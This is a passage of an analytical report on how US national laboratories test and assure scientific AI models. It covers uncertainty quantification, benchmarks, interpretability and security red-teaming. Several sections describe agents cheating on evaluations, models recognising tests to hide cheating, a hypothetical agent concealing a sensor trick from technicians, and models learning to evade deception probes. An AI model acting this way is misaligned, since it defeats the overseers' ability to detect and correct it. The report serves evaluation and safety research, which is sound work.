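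If nobody has tested a model for limitations, its card may list none, and a hurried user could easily take that as a good sign. ModCon has also shown that AI can write the cards, and its planned "AI Discovery Engine" will use them to assemble workflows from plain-language requests. One AI system could therefore choose a model based on a description that another AI system wrote. Automatically linking each card to the harness results would make this much less worrying.

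The best-practices team, with 23 members from 11 laboratories, asked each team building Genesis models to name up to five research needs, then grouped similar answers and ranked them. Seven teams named surrogate models, five named code development, and five named adversarial evaluation, which ranked third among the 13 needs.

This is a modest sign that model builders want harder tests, though the Department of Energy cautioned that only a small subset of teams had replied. "Adversarial evaluation" could also mean several things, from attacking a model with hostile inputs to having one AI system look for flaws in another's hypothesis. Neither uncertainty nor misalignment had its own category among the 13, though a team that asked for surrogates may well have expected error bars with them.

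### Error bars with a guarantee

A benchmark score describes a model's average performance, but an engineer working on one design needs to know how wrong the prediction for that design may be. Conformal prediction can use almost any model's past errors to calculate an error bar that contains the true value at a known rate.

Suppose a model predicts the melting points of alloys, and engineers want intervals that contain the true value 90 percent of the time. They proceed as follows:

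1. They train the model and set aside 99 alloys that it has not seen, with measured melting points. These are the calibration cases.
2. They compute the size of the model's error on each of the 99 and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. They take the 90th smallest error, say 40 degrees, as the half-width of every interval.
4. If the model predicts 1,500 degrees for a new alloy, they report 1,460 to 1,540.

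If the new alloy is no different in kind from the other 99, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The interval contains the true melting point if that error is among the 90 smallest, which has a 90% chance of happening.

In general, with *n* calibration cases and a target rate of 1 − α, the engineers use the error with rank

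*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here *k* is 100 × 0.9, or 90. The extra 1 stands for the new alloy. Nine calibration cases are just enough for a 90 percent interval, whose half-width is then the largest error of the nine. With eight, no finite interval carries the guarantee.

This argument holds even for a poor model, whose intervals will be wide. But the guarantee covers only the average over all alloys, and the basic method gives every alloy an interval of the same width, as *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) explains. If nine in ten alloys are common types and the intervals contain the true value for 95 percent of those, they could contain it for only 45 percent of the rare types and still average 90 percent.

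The counting argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Random draws from a single pool of alloys satisfy this condition.

An agent that explores new materials chooses its samples rather than drawing them at random, and it may move from familiar alloys to a family for which the model's predictions are less accurate. If the errors follow a bell curve and their typical size doubles while the intervals stay the same width, intervals still labeled "90 percent" will contain the true value only about 59 percent of the time.

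The agent's choices can make the model's prediction intervals unreliable even within the original pool. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 alloys that are all equally strong, though the agent doesn't know it. The model overestimates some and underestimates others, and its 90 percent intervals miss the true strength of about 100 of them, roughly 50 in each direction. The agent then picks the ten alloys with the highest predicted strength. Because the alloys are equally strong, these are the ten largest overestimates, and all ten intervals miss, even though about 900 of the 1,000 intervals contain the true strength.

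A laboratory can correct the intervals by measuring a random sample of the alloys that the agent selects and recalibrating on those measurements. This works as long as the agent keeps choosing alloys in the same way, but it uses laboratory time that the agent was supposed to save.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025), partly funded by the laboratory-directed research programme at Los Alamos, concerns models of the forces between atoms. The mathematical form of these models prevents them from matching the data exactly, however many examples they are trained on. An error estimate that reflects only a shortage of data will therefore be too small.

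### From exam questions to working agents

Argonne's evaluation work began before Genesis, in AuroraGPT, the laboratory's project to build foundation models for science. According to Argonne's *Evaluation and Safety*, Franck Cappello leads the AuroraGPT evaluation team. He now also co-leads ModCon's best-practices team, so some of AuroraGPT's evaluation work and staff carried over to Genesis.

Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025), in *EAIRA*, set out a methodology for judging language models as research assistants. It combines four kinds of test:

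| Test | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A model answers fixed questions and software marks them | Shows little about extended research |
| Open response | A model writes code or a free answer to a problem with a known solution | Free answers are harder to mark |
| Lab-style experiment | An expert works on a real problem with the model for 4 to 12 hours, guided by a supervisor | Takes a lot of expert time |
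| Field-style experiment | Software analyses thousands of exchanges from scientists' everyday work | Gives less detail about each failure |

The methodology also covers uncertainty and safety, including tests for dangerous chemistry. Its most original part is its large-scale lab-style and field-style experiments, but most of the numbers published so far come from multiple-choice tests.

For one of these, called AI4S, Argonne brought together 140 experts. People wrote 720 questions and AI wrote 260, on physics, chemistry, climate, astrophysics and computer science. By February 2025, reviewers had assessed 317 questions and accepted 254, or 80 percent. The researchers reported an acceptance rate of about 25 percent, which they took as a sign of how hard good questions are to write, but their figure is a share of all the questions, including those not yet reviewed.

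Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 20 percent on the accepted questions, the score expected from random guessing with five options per question. A larger version scored 26 percent, compared with 49 percent on GPQA, an established set of hard science questions. Cappello and colleagues concluded that AI4S was the harder test.

The question writers could test their drafts on small models such as Llama 3 and adjust them until the model struggled, so Llama 3's low score partly reflects how the questions were written. Its scores of 22 percent on easy questions and 14 percent on hard ones are also weak support for the difficulty ratings, since each has a standard error of nearly five points.

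Models have improved so much since then that the scores are mainly of historical interest. Argonne expected this and planned to keep adding new questions, with AI writing and checking more of them. A drawback of that approach had already appeared in an automatically written climate test, where several of the 752 questions were near-duplicates.

A newer study, *HEPTABench* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026), tests coding agents on the sort of particle physics calculation that physicists do. It is a project of the University of Alabama and Fermilab and acknowledges a Genesis award. Four agents, two using Anthropic's models and two using OpenAI's, had to work out how well a detector some way from a collider could find a hypothetical long-lived particle. Each agent made five attempts with ordinary programming tools and five with specialised physics tools added, for a total of 40 attempts.

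The researchers compared each result with their own reference calculation and counted a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 as a pass. All 20 attempts with the physics tools passed, compared with 3 of 20 with ordinary tools. The predicted number of detectable particles was typically off by 2 to 5 percent with the physics tools, depending on the agent, and by anything from 30 percent to a factor of nearly nine without them.

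In a separate experiment on eight kinds of particle decay, the symbolic tools raised the success rate of a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 8 to 79 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time without them.

These results show the value of testing an agent together with its tools. In early trials, OpenAI's models did not use the physics tools until a line in their instructions mentioned them, and a test of the model alone would not have revealed this. But the physics tools carry out most steps of the reference calculation, so close agreement with it is not very surprising. Five attempts per agent are also too few to establish reliability, since an agent that fails 45 percent of the time would still pass all five about once in 20.

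### What the National Academies found missing

In December 2025 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation*, a report on how the department should use foundation models. It supports much more use of them but is blunt about testing.

Besides quantifying a simulation's uncertainty, engineers normally verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against the real world. The committee concluded that comparable methods for foundation models do not yet exist and that the methods used for simulations do not transfer directly.

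The first difficulty is verification. A conventional reactor code solves known equations, and an engineer can run it on a finer grid to check whether the answer converges. A foundation model has billions of learned parameters and no identifiable equation to solve. Its output may also vary with the random initialization of its training or the hardware it runs on. Verification is even harder when a company keeps its model's inner workings secret.

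The committee wanted higher-stakes uses to require stronger evidence. For exploratory research, a model might only need reproducible results that are consistent with the laws of physics. For regulatory use, its developers would also have to document its data and training and show that its error estimates are reliable on data like the department's own. A model that controls equipment would need guaranteed response times, tests of how it reacts to interventions and a safe way to fail.

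Such a model would also go through trials in stages, first with a simulator, then with the real control hardware, and then in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but its outputs change nothing. Any later change to the model, including every update of a self-improving model, would require qualifying it again.

Until such standards exist, the National Academies would allow foundation models for exploration, surrogate modelling and advice, but not for control, safety protection or licensing. The committee recommended that the department lead work on the standards. ModCon's harness and leaderboard provide the shared benchmarks that are part of this recommendation, but ModCon's presentations in April and May included no tiers of proof or staged trials.

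The committee also expected AI to increase the need for physical experiments, which is in some tension with the hope that it will make science faster. DeBardeleben (2026), at Los Alamos, develops this point in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. The paper argues that if AI makes hypotheses and analysis easy to produce, the slow part of science will be finding out which results are true. DeBardeleben accepts, up to a point, that better AI will make checking easier too, but notes that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

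He also warns that agreement among several models proves little if they share training data and make the same mistakes. This concern applies to some Genesis teams, which already use a language model to judge outputs. Doing so is an easy way to catch careless errors, but it works poorly for misconceptions that both models hold.

### How much of this helps with misalignment

Much of this work has little to do with misalignment, although a misaligned system is certainly unreliable. Conformal intervals for alloys, for example, concern models that have no aims. The work on testing agents, where evaluators have to stop the agent from cheating, is more useful for studying misalignment.

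*MLIPilot* (2026) describes an agent that trains models of the forces between atoms and receives a score for each. The agent may edit only part of one file. Before each submission, the software checks a digital fingerprint of the test code and scoring rules against the original, so the agent can't raise its score by rewriting the test. The agent could still exploit a flaw in the test without changing any file, like the hypothetical agent that heated the light sensor.

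Menzo and colleagues scan the record of each attempt for signs that the agent tried to reach the reference answers. They count a flagged attempt as zero but keep its original grade and the evidence. They do this so that cheating doesn't inflate the physics scores, so the work belongs under correctness. But an agent that looks for the reference answers is pursuing a score rather than the physics. Studying when and why agents do this would be misalignment research, and could use the same software and records.

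Repeated trials and audits of rare errors are also useful for testing whether agents deceive their operators. If an agent does so once in 500 runs, a single run will almost certainly miss it, and an average score will barely reflect it. ModCon's harness could run such tests if someone wrote the benchmarks.

The statistics carry over less well, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without cheating. If it behaves the same way in real work, its operators can be 95 percent confident that it cheats in fewer than about 3 tasks in 1,000. Now suppose the agent would cheat on 200 in 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 95 percent of tests and doesn't cheat in those. Evaluators would see it cheat in about 10 tests in 1,000, a twentieth of the real rate. If it recognised every test, they would see no cheating, however large the benchmark.

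This is another failure of exchangeability. With the alloys, the new cases differ from the calibration cases because the agent has moved on to other materials. Here the tasks may be identical, but the model responds differently when it detects that it is being tested. Engineers can sometimes recognize an unfamiliar alloy from its composition. They have no such simple check for whether a model has detected a test, although its written reasoning may show this.

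Argonne's field-style experiments partly avoid the problem because they draw on real work, so there is no test for an agent to recognise. However, they rely on a scientist noticing that something went wrong, which a deceptive agent would try to prevent. A laboratory could plant a few tasks with known answers among the real ones, provided that they look just like the rest. The shadow mode that the National Academies recommend is easier for an agent to detect, because an agent has a good clue that it is still being tested when its commands have no physical effect.

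## Explaining and probing models

A model that recognises when it is being tested can pass any number of tests, but its internal calculations might still show that it recognised them. Researchers use interpretability methods to study those calculations, while explainability methods only link a model's output to its inputs. Suppose a model at a power plant predicts that a pump will fail within a week. An explainability method might attribute most of that prediction to a rise in vibration. An interpretability researcher would look for the part of the network that responds to vibration, then switch it off and see whether the prediction changes. An engineer can often get an attribution by rerunning the model with altered readings, but interpretability research requires access to the model's internals.

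Terminology varies between sources. The Department of Energy grouped both kinds of method under "explainable AI" in its 2025 call for ModCon proposals, and *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the study of a model's internal mechanism as "global" explanation.

Scientists and safety researchers also have different reasons for looking inside a model. A physicist may hope that a network that predicts turbulence well has picked up a regularity nobody has written down, while a safety researcher wants to know whether a model has unwanted aims. The physicist can succeed while understanding very little of the network. If it has 1,000 internal features and the physicist understands ten, one of those ten may still suggest a new experiment, but a safety researcher who understands ten would still have to check the other 990 for unwanted aims. The experiment may also show that the physicist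 misread the network, whereas safety researchers rarely have an independent way to check what a model's aims are.

### ModCon's safety and security team

ModCon's safety and security team, led by Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), is responsible for explaining models. In April 2026 the Department of Energy named eight members, five from PNNL, two from Jefferson Lab (a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia) and one from Oak Ridge. The eight probably amount to fewer than eight full-time researchers, because at least two have other ModCon duties. Hodas also co-leads the larger group that builds ModCon's shared AI tools, and Natalie Isenberg is also on the best-practices team. The team's stated goal is to develop frameworks, methods and safeguards that "guarantee safety and security across the scientific AI lifecycle", although no existing method could guarantee that.

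The team is building a set of AI agents that examine a model and report to the people who made it:

1. The model team hands over its source code, the model's architecture and weights, and instructions for running it. It also provides a description of the model's design, training and purpose, and examples of inputs with their outputs.
2. A "fingerprinting" agent uses language models to turn this material into a structured dossier for the other agents.
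3. An uncertainty agent makes a baseline estimate of how wrong the model's outputs may be.
4. Red-team agents look for vulnerabilities and exploit them, while blue-team agents try to defend the model.
5. An explainability agent helps the model team understand how the model works with given inputs and outputs.
6. The model team receives a report with suggested actions.

Developers can run the agents on a laptop, in a testing environment or as part of continuous integration, in which software automatically checks each change to a program. With continuous integration, nobody has to remember to run the checks, but it would miss a self-improving model's updates unless retraining also triggered the checks.

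A mistake in the dossier could affect every later step. If engineers built a reactor surrogate for both start-up and steady operation, but the language model records only steady operation, the uncertainty agent may never test start-up and the red team may never attack it. The report would then show no start-up problems only because neither had examined it. An engineer could catch the omission by reading the dossier, which takes a few minutes, but only if the process allows time for it.

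The list of required materials also limits which models can go through the full process. A laboratory has the weights and code of a surrogate it built itself, but usually won't have those of a partner company's frontier model. The red-team agents could still attack such a model without them.

None of the agents is specifically assigned to look for misalignment. The red team could do it, since searching for deception is a kind of red-teaming, but ModCon describes that team's work as finding vulnerabilities to secure the model. Examples of inputs and outputs also capture little of an agent's behaviour. The hypothetical agent that heated a faulty light sensor did so over weeks of experiments, and a sample of its individual answers might contain nothing odd.

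### Code but no published results

In January 2026, ModCon's public code repository, *Explainability Analysis with SHAP and Captum*, contained two example notebooks (documents that mix code with explanation). One analyses predictions of electricity consumption. The other explains the outputs of two standard image classifiers and has a setting for pictures of materials. Both use existing open-source packages, as the department's call had encouraged. A compatibility bug stopped both notebooks from running on the developers' version of Python, 3.13, and they advised users to switch to an older version. The repository had no formal releases and reported no findings about any Genesis model.

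In May 2026 Corley gave a department server address for the team's code. Corley also described six live demonstrations from ModCon's April hackathon, none by the safety and security team. In October the department's guidance for Genesis grant teams, *AI Security and Safety*, recommended three outside tools for attacking and evaluating AI systems but did not mention ModCon's agents. The Department of Energy's November version of ModCon's web page offered templates and skills for agents but no results from the safety team.

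These public materials include neither a paper on the pipeline nor a measurement of how well it works. The team could measure this fairly easily by planting known faults in twenty models, running the agents on those and on twenty sound models, and counting the faults they find and the false alarms.

ModCon may have little incentive to hurry its work on explaining models. According to the Department of Energy's description of the consortium on GitHub, it measures success through benchmarks of accuracy, robustness and time to solution, and through case studies of faster work. The safety team could claim some credit for robustness, but a good explanation of a model would not directly improve any of the benchmark results.

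### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP, one of the packages in the notebooks, is named after Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. The online textbook chapter *Deep Model Explainability* explains that GradientSHAP, which the team uses on image classifiers, approximates the same values.

Take a model that predicts how far a town's electricity demand will exceed that of an ordinary day. Hot weather (A) alone adds 4 megawatts and a working day (B) alone adds 2. Both together add 10, because the offices run their air conditioning only on hot working days. The separate effects account for 6 of the 10 megawatts, so the analyst has to decide how to divide the other 4. Shapley's method is to add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each contributes:

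| Order | A contributes | B contributes |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 6 |
| B, then A | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

Each input gets its separate effect plus half of the extra 4 megawatts, so heat accounts for 6 megawatts and the working day for 4.

In general, let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when it has only the inputs in the set *S*. With *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

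where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds at that point. The shares always sum to the difference between the full prediction and the output with no inputs. An exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because 30 inputs already have more than a billion possible sets, so most software approximates.

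The analyst also has to choose a baseline value to replace an input when the software removes it. A demand model cannot run without a temperature, so the software might substitute the average for the year. The analysis attributes much of the high demand in July to heat if the baseline is a mild spring day, but almost none if it is another hot July day. Both answers are correct, but an engineer who doesn't know the baseline could easily misread them.

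Shapley values are hard to use for questions about a model's aims, mainly because the formula uses only outputs. Suppose two agents advise grid operators on when to start a reserve power plant. One is trying to prevent blackouts, while the other is trying to earn high ratings, which it has learned operators give when the reserve is running on hot working days. If both give the same advice for every combination of heat and working day, their Shapley values are identical, even though the agents may act very differently once the operators stop giving ratings.

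Attribution can expose an unwanted aim if the analyst includes the right input. For example, the agent discussed earlier heats a faulty sensor but leaves the heater off when a technician comes to check the coatings. The heater scores 1 when on and 0 when off, and the baseline is a sound sensor and no visit. A faulty sensor alone gives 1, a visit alone gives 0, and the two together give 0. On a day with both, the heater is off and nothing looks wrong, but the faulty sensor's share is +½ and the visit's share is −½, so the analyst can see that the visit changed what the agent did.

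This works only if someone suspects that visits matter, and only on days with a visit, because on other days the visit input equals its baseline and gets a share of zero. It also doesn't show why the agent behaves as it does. The agent might be hiding its trick from the technician or following a rule against running heaters near people.

### Features and probes

A researcher could distinguish those reasons by looking at what the network computes between its input and its output. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so reading activations one at a time rarely works. A sparse autoencoder converts the list into a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one thing.

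In a basic version, the autoencoder turns the activations *x* into a list of non-negative feature strengths *f*, then uses *f* to compute a reconstruction *x̂*. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*.

The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a rougher reconstruction. Researchers then name each feature based on the inputs that activate it. They often have a language model choose the names, which is much faster but can introduce plausible mistakes.

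Worries about AI safety drove much of this research, according to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), but scientists have since used the same technique on protein models and medical images. *PhysSAE* (2026), a university project with no national laboratory involvement, applied sparse autoencoders to physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve an equation partly through a penalty for violating it. Across 12 equations, the researchers found features that followed shocks, moving fronts, interfaces and solitons (waves that keep their shape as they travel).

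A network may not use a feature that coincides with a shock, so the researchers removed features and found that the solution changed where the matching phenomenon occurred. They also ran control networks and a test they had specified in advance, which showed that the trained networks encoded the terms of their equations. In networks that had failed to learn, the features mostly tracked coordinates.

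That last result is useful in practice because an engineer might reject a surrogate whose features track only position, even if its errors look small on the cases tested so far. The experiment is better evidence that the method works than that it can discover new physics, because the researchers had built the equations into the training and so recovered physics they already knew.

Safety researchers often use a simpler tool called a probe. They record a model's activations as it reads true and false statements, then train a classifier to tell the two apart. A linear probe calculates *w* · *x* + *b*, where *x* is the list of activations and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. It classifies a statement as true if the result is positive and false if it is negative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) notes that researchers have used probes to study truthfulness and to look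 for sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger sets off hidden behaviour. A probe does not rely on the model's own answers, so it is useful to evaluators when the model might recognise a test.

Probes can also find meaningless patterns. If a layer has 4,096 activations and researchers have 100 labelled examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers have to test the probe on new examples to know whether it has learned anything. Getting trustworthy labels is harder. A probe for deception needs examples in which the model is certainly deceiving someone. Researchers can produce these by deliberately training a sleeper agent, but an aim that arose by accident may look different inside the network.

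### Who does this research

Much of the expertise in interpretability is outside the national laboratories. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), for example, has contributors from universities, nonprofit groups and companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An author list is only a rough guide to who works on a subject, however, and laboratory scientists can publish on interpretability outside ModCon.

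PNNL is working on interpretability, simulation, assurance and cybersecurity for a foundation model of the US power grid, one of ModCon's first projects. The project team is preparing more than 200 terabytes of grid data for the model. PNNL says the interpretability work is meant to support trustworthy use in real grid operations, but it gives no method or result. This is a scientific model, and an operator would mainly want to know whether it relies on sensible signals when it predicts an overload.

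Acknowledgements can make it hard to tell who paid for a piece of safety research. Those in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) list computing from the Department of Energy and, for one contributor, support from DSO National Laboratories, a defence research organisation in Singapore. A count of the department's assurance grants would miss the computing time, but counting the whole paper as department-funded would overstate the department's contribution.

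### How much would help to detect misalignment

The best argument that scientific interpretability will help is that researchers can check its findings against known physics. If a researcher concludes that part of a network calculates a shock, the equation determines where the shock should be. Nobody has an equivalent reference for a language model's aims. Physics networks are therefore a good place to find out which interpretability methods give false answers. If a method misreads a network solving a known equation, there is little reason to trust it to detect deception. The controls in *PhysSAE* would also apply to language models. A safety researcher can remove a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes, or run the same analysis on a control model that should not have the feature.

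The laboratories also have suitable computers. The Department of Energy reports that ModCon's agent team ran 1.4 billion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) through Llama 3.3 70B, a general language model from Meta, in 35 minutes on 2,048 nodes of Argonne's Aurora supercomputer. Researchers can study that model's internals because anyone can download its weights. Saving the activations of one layer for all those tokens would take about 23 terabytes, roughly a ninth of the size of the grid data.

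However, a method that works perfectly on shocks might be no use for finding an agent's aim. Researchers can plot a shock's location, but the heater agent's aim has no location and would show up, if at all, in how the agent chooses between actions across many situations. A physics network also never reacts to being studied, whereas a language model trained using a deception probe's warnings may learn to avoid setting off the probe while still deceiving people.

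Self-improving models add another problem, because a feature's role may change when the model updates. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* notes that researchers have seldom used sparse autoencoders to track how a model's features develop during training. An outdated label would mislead scientists too, but they would probably find the error through comparison with new measurements.

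Attributions for demand models and image classifiers will be of little help in detecting misalignment, and features in physics networks will help mostly by ruling out bad methods. The laboratories could contribute much more by using the same techniques on language models that act as agents. For example, they could put an open model in charge of a simulated laboratory with a faulty sensor and record its activations when it exploits the fault and when it reports the fault. They could then train a probe on some kinds of fault and test it on others. The probe would have to outperform a person or another model reading the agent's notes.

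ModCon's pipeline already calls for a model's weights, so adding an agent to run such probes would be a fairly small design change. The agent would work on open models and on models the laboratories train themselves. To probe a partner's frontier model, a laboratory would need the company to share the weights or run the probe itself.

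## Security research and national-security testing of frontier models

Companies give government testers unusually deep access to frontier models, but mostly for security work. "Security" can mean protecting models and data from intruders, resisting inputs crafted to mislead a model, or testing whether a model gives its users dangerous knowledge. For example, if a weapons laboratory runs a chatbot for its engineers, encrypting the weights would stop a hacker from copying them, but it would not stop the chatbot from quoting a supplier's doctored manual as fact or helping an engineer with a valid login make a bomb at home.

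Of the five questions about an AI system, the ones about the hacker and the doctored manual concern security, and the one about the bomb concerns misuse. The laboratories work on all of these problems, but most of the work began before Genesis and is funded from other budgets.

### Protecting models and data

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia each hold sensitive data that they cannot easily share with one another. Over about a year they trained a prototype language model, Chandler, without pooling those data, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model*. Each laboratory trains its own copy of the model for one round and sends out only the weights. Software then averages the three sets:

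*w* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃) / 3.

If one weight comes out as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 at the three sites, all of them start the next round with 0.5.

The files stay where they are, but a model's weights can retain some of the data it was trained on. A model that has memorised a sentence from a secret report could repeat it to someone not authorised to read it. The researchers are still working on preventing this. Averaging the weights also spreads errors from one laboratory to the others. If an intruder tampers with one laboratory's data and shifts a weight there by 0.3, the shared weight moves by 0.1 at all three.

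The Department of Homeland Security's science directorate joined Genesis in July 2026 to work on software assurance, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The directorate wants to use AI tools from Genesis to find weaknesses in the software behind critical infrastructure. The plan is mostly to test software with AI rather than to test the AI itself. Finding a flaw in a water utility's control software would make the utility safer, but it wouldn't show how far to trust the tool that found it. A tool that catches 90 percent of flaws would still miss about two in a program that has 20.

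NIST joined after Homeland Security and aims to develop agents that detect and respond to cyberattacks. Researchers at centres that NIST runs with MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, will evaluate agents for protecting power grids, water systems and health care. This evaluation is closer to AI assurance because it tests the agents themselves.

### Attacking models to find their weaknesses

Oak Ridge National Laboratory set up its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in 2023 to address threats that come with the spread of AI, as described in its *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research*. The centre examines hardware, data suppliers and human procedures as well as models, according to the laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It also studies weaknesses in the AI that international monitors use to detect nuclear proliferation.

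CAISER has two main tools. Lantern lets a researcher try out attacks interactively, and Photon automates the search on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* explains how Photon works:

1. It tries attacks from the published literature on the target model.
2. It refines the attacks that work and keeps looking for new weaknesses.
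3. Its many attack programs share their findings as they run, so that all of them can build on a success.
4. It stops when further attacks no longer make the model perform worse.

Photon can send a model 60,000 prompts an hour to try to unlock forbidden behaviour. This volume helps to find rare failures. If an attack succeeds once in 100,000 independent attempts, five hours of testing give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. People trying 200 prompts a day would need about six working years for the same chance. Photon should do better than this estimate because its attempts build on one another.

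Nobody can read 60,000 answers an hour, so software presumably has to judge which attacks succeeded. If it mistook 1 percent of harmless answers for successful attacks, researchers would have up to 600 false reports to sort out per hour of testing. A search that starts from published attacks may also miss a completely new kind of weakness.

CAISER's partners include Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. CAISER's director, Edmon Begoli, said of the field, "We don't understand all the vulnerabilities".

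Livermore and the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office offer a similar service to the energy industry. In April 2026 they launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed, where utilities and their suppliers can upload a model and run attacks on it (Department of Energy, *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026). The testbed measures how easily an attacker can manipulate the model or extract private data from it, and lets users compare models.

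Such comparisons can change which model a utility should buy. One model might predict electricity demand to within 1 percent in normal conditions but be off by 12 percent under attack, while another is off by 2 percent normally and 3 percent under attack. The first would score better on an ordinary accuracy test, but a grid operator might well want the second.

### Why nuclear tests need the government

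Companies can test for many dangers themselves. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). (CAISSI is a newer abbreviation for the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI.)

AI companies have particular trouble testing their models for nuclear weapons risks because governments have kept much of the science secret since the 1940s. If a chatbot gives a detailed answer about weapon design, a company's physicist can compare it only with the open literature, which omits the most important details, and so can't tell whether the answer is nonsense or close to a real design. A weapons designer at Los Alamos could judge the answer but may not be free to share that judgment, since even confirming that it is correct could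 reveal a secret. Hiring retired designers wouldn't help much, because they have to keep the same secrets.

People with clearances therefore have to do the testing, on computers approved for secret work. NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. NNSA is indispensable because the work is secret, but that secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking its results.

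### The nuclear-question classifier

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic went on to build a classifier that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. Anthropic describes the process:

1. NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of signs that separate questions about building weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic to see it.
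2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, using examples from NNSA, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier, and the two repeated the cycle.

The artificial prompts worked for both NNSA, which could not reveal secrets, and Anthropic, which did not want to hand over its users' conversations. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

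The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures reveal the make-up of the test. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, all the errors were missed concerning prompts, so

0.052 × *p* = 0.038,

which makes *p* about 0.73. A test of 300 prompts would therefore contain about 219 concerning prompts and only 81 harmless ones.

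The classifier flagged none of the 81 harmless prompts, which is a good result, but the test was too small to show that its false-alarm rate is very low. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6 percent of harmless prompts would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 81. The true rate may be far lower. The published account also does not make clear whether the final figures come from fresh prompts or from prompts already used to refine the classifier. Reusing prompts would make the figures look too good.

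Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real conversations and found false alarms. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged some people who were only discussing events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence that the classifier works than its results on artificial prompts, but the red-teamers' questions were deliberately concerning, and a real bomb-maker would probably be more careful.

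Anthropic planned to share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. NNSA's list might be the most valuable part of the project for those companies, because they could build their own classifiers but could not write the list.

### Los Alamos and biological risk

Biology is less secret, but much of it requires hands-on skill. OpenAI explained in 2024 that a person may be able to describe a laboratory technique in writing and still fail to carry it out. A newer model that could see and hear might also help a beginner in ways a written test would miss, for example by spotting badly assembled equipment through a camera.

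Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI tested people doing laboratory work with help from AI. According to Los Alamos, they first planned to measure how much GPT-4o helped experts with a safe standard procedure. The results the laboratory described a year later concern novices, who learned with AI guidance to engineer bacteria to produce insulin, a harmless stand-in for more dangerous tasks. The laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) concludes that AI can raise novices' skills, for good purposes or bad, but does not report by how much.

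Some beginners would succeed with just a textbook and a search engine, so the size of the effect matters. Suppose 12 of 20 people succeed with AI and 9 of 20 without it. The difference is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 16, so it could easily be chance. Detecting that difference reliably would take well over 100 people in each group, and each person would need bench space, materials and supervision. This is a good reason to use a national laboratory. The models tested are also now well behind the frontier, and repeating the experiment for each new model would be expensive.

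### TRAINS and the Commerce Department's centre

In November 2024, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to coordinate such work. Besides Commerce, it included the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names ten national laboratories as members: the three weapons laboratories, five overseen by the Office of Science, and Idaho and Savannah River. Members were to develop new tests, assess risks together and red-team models.

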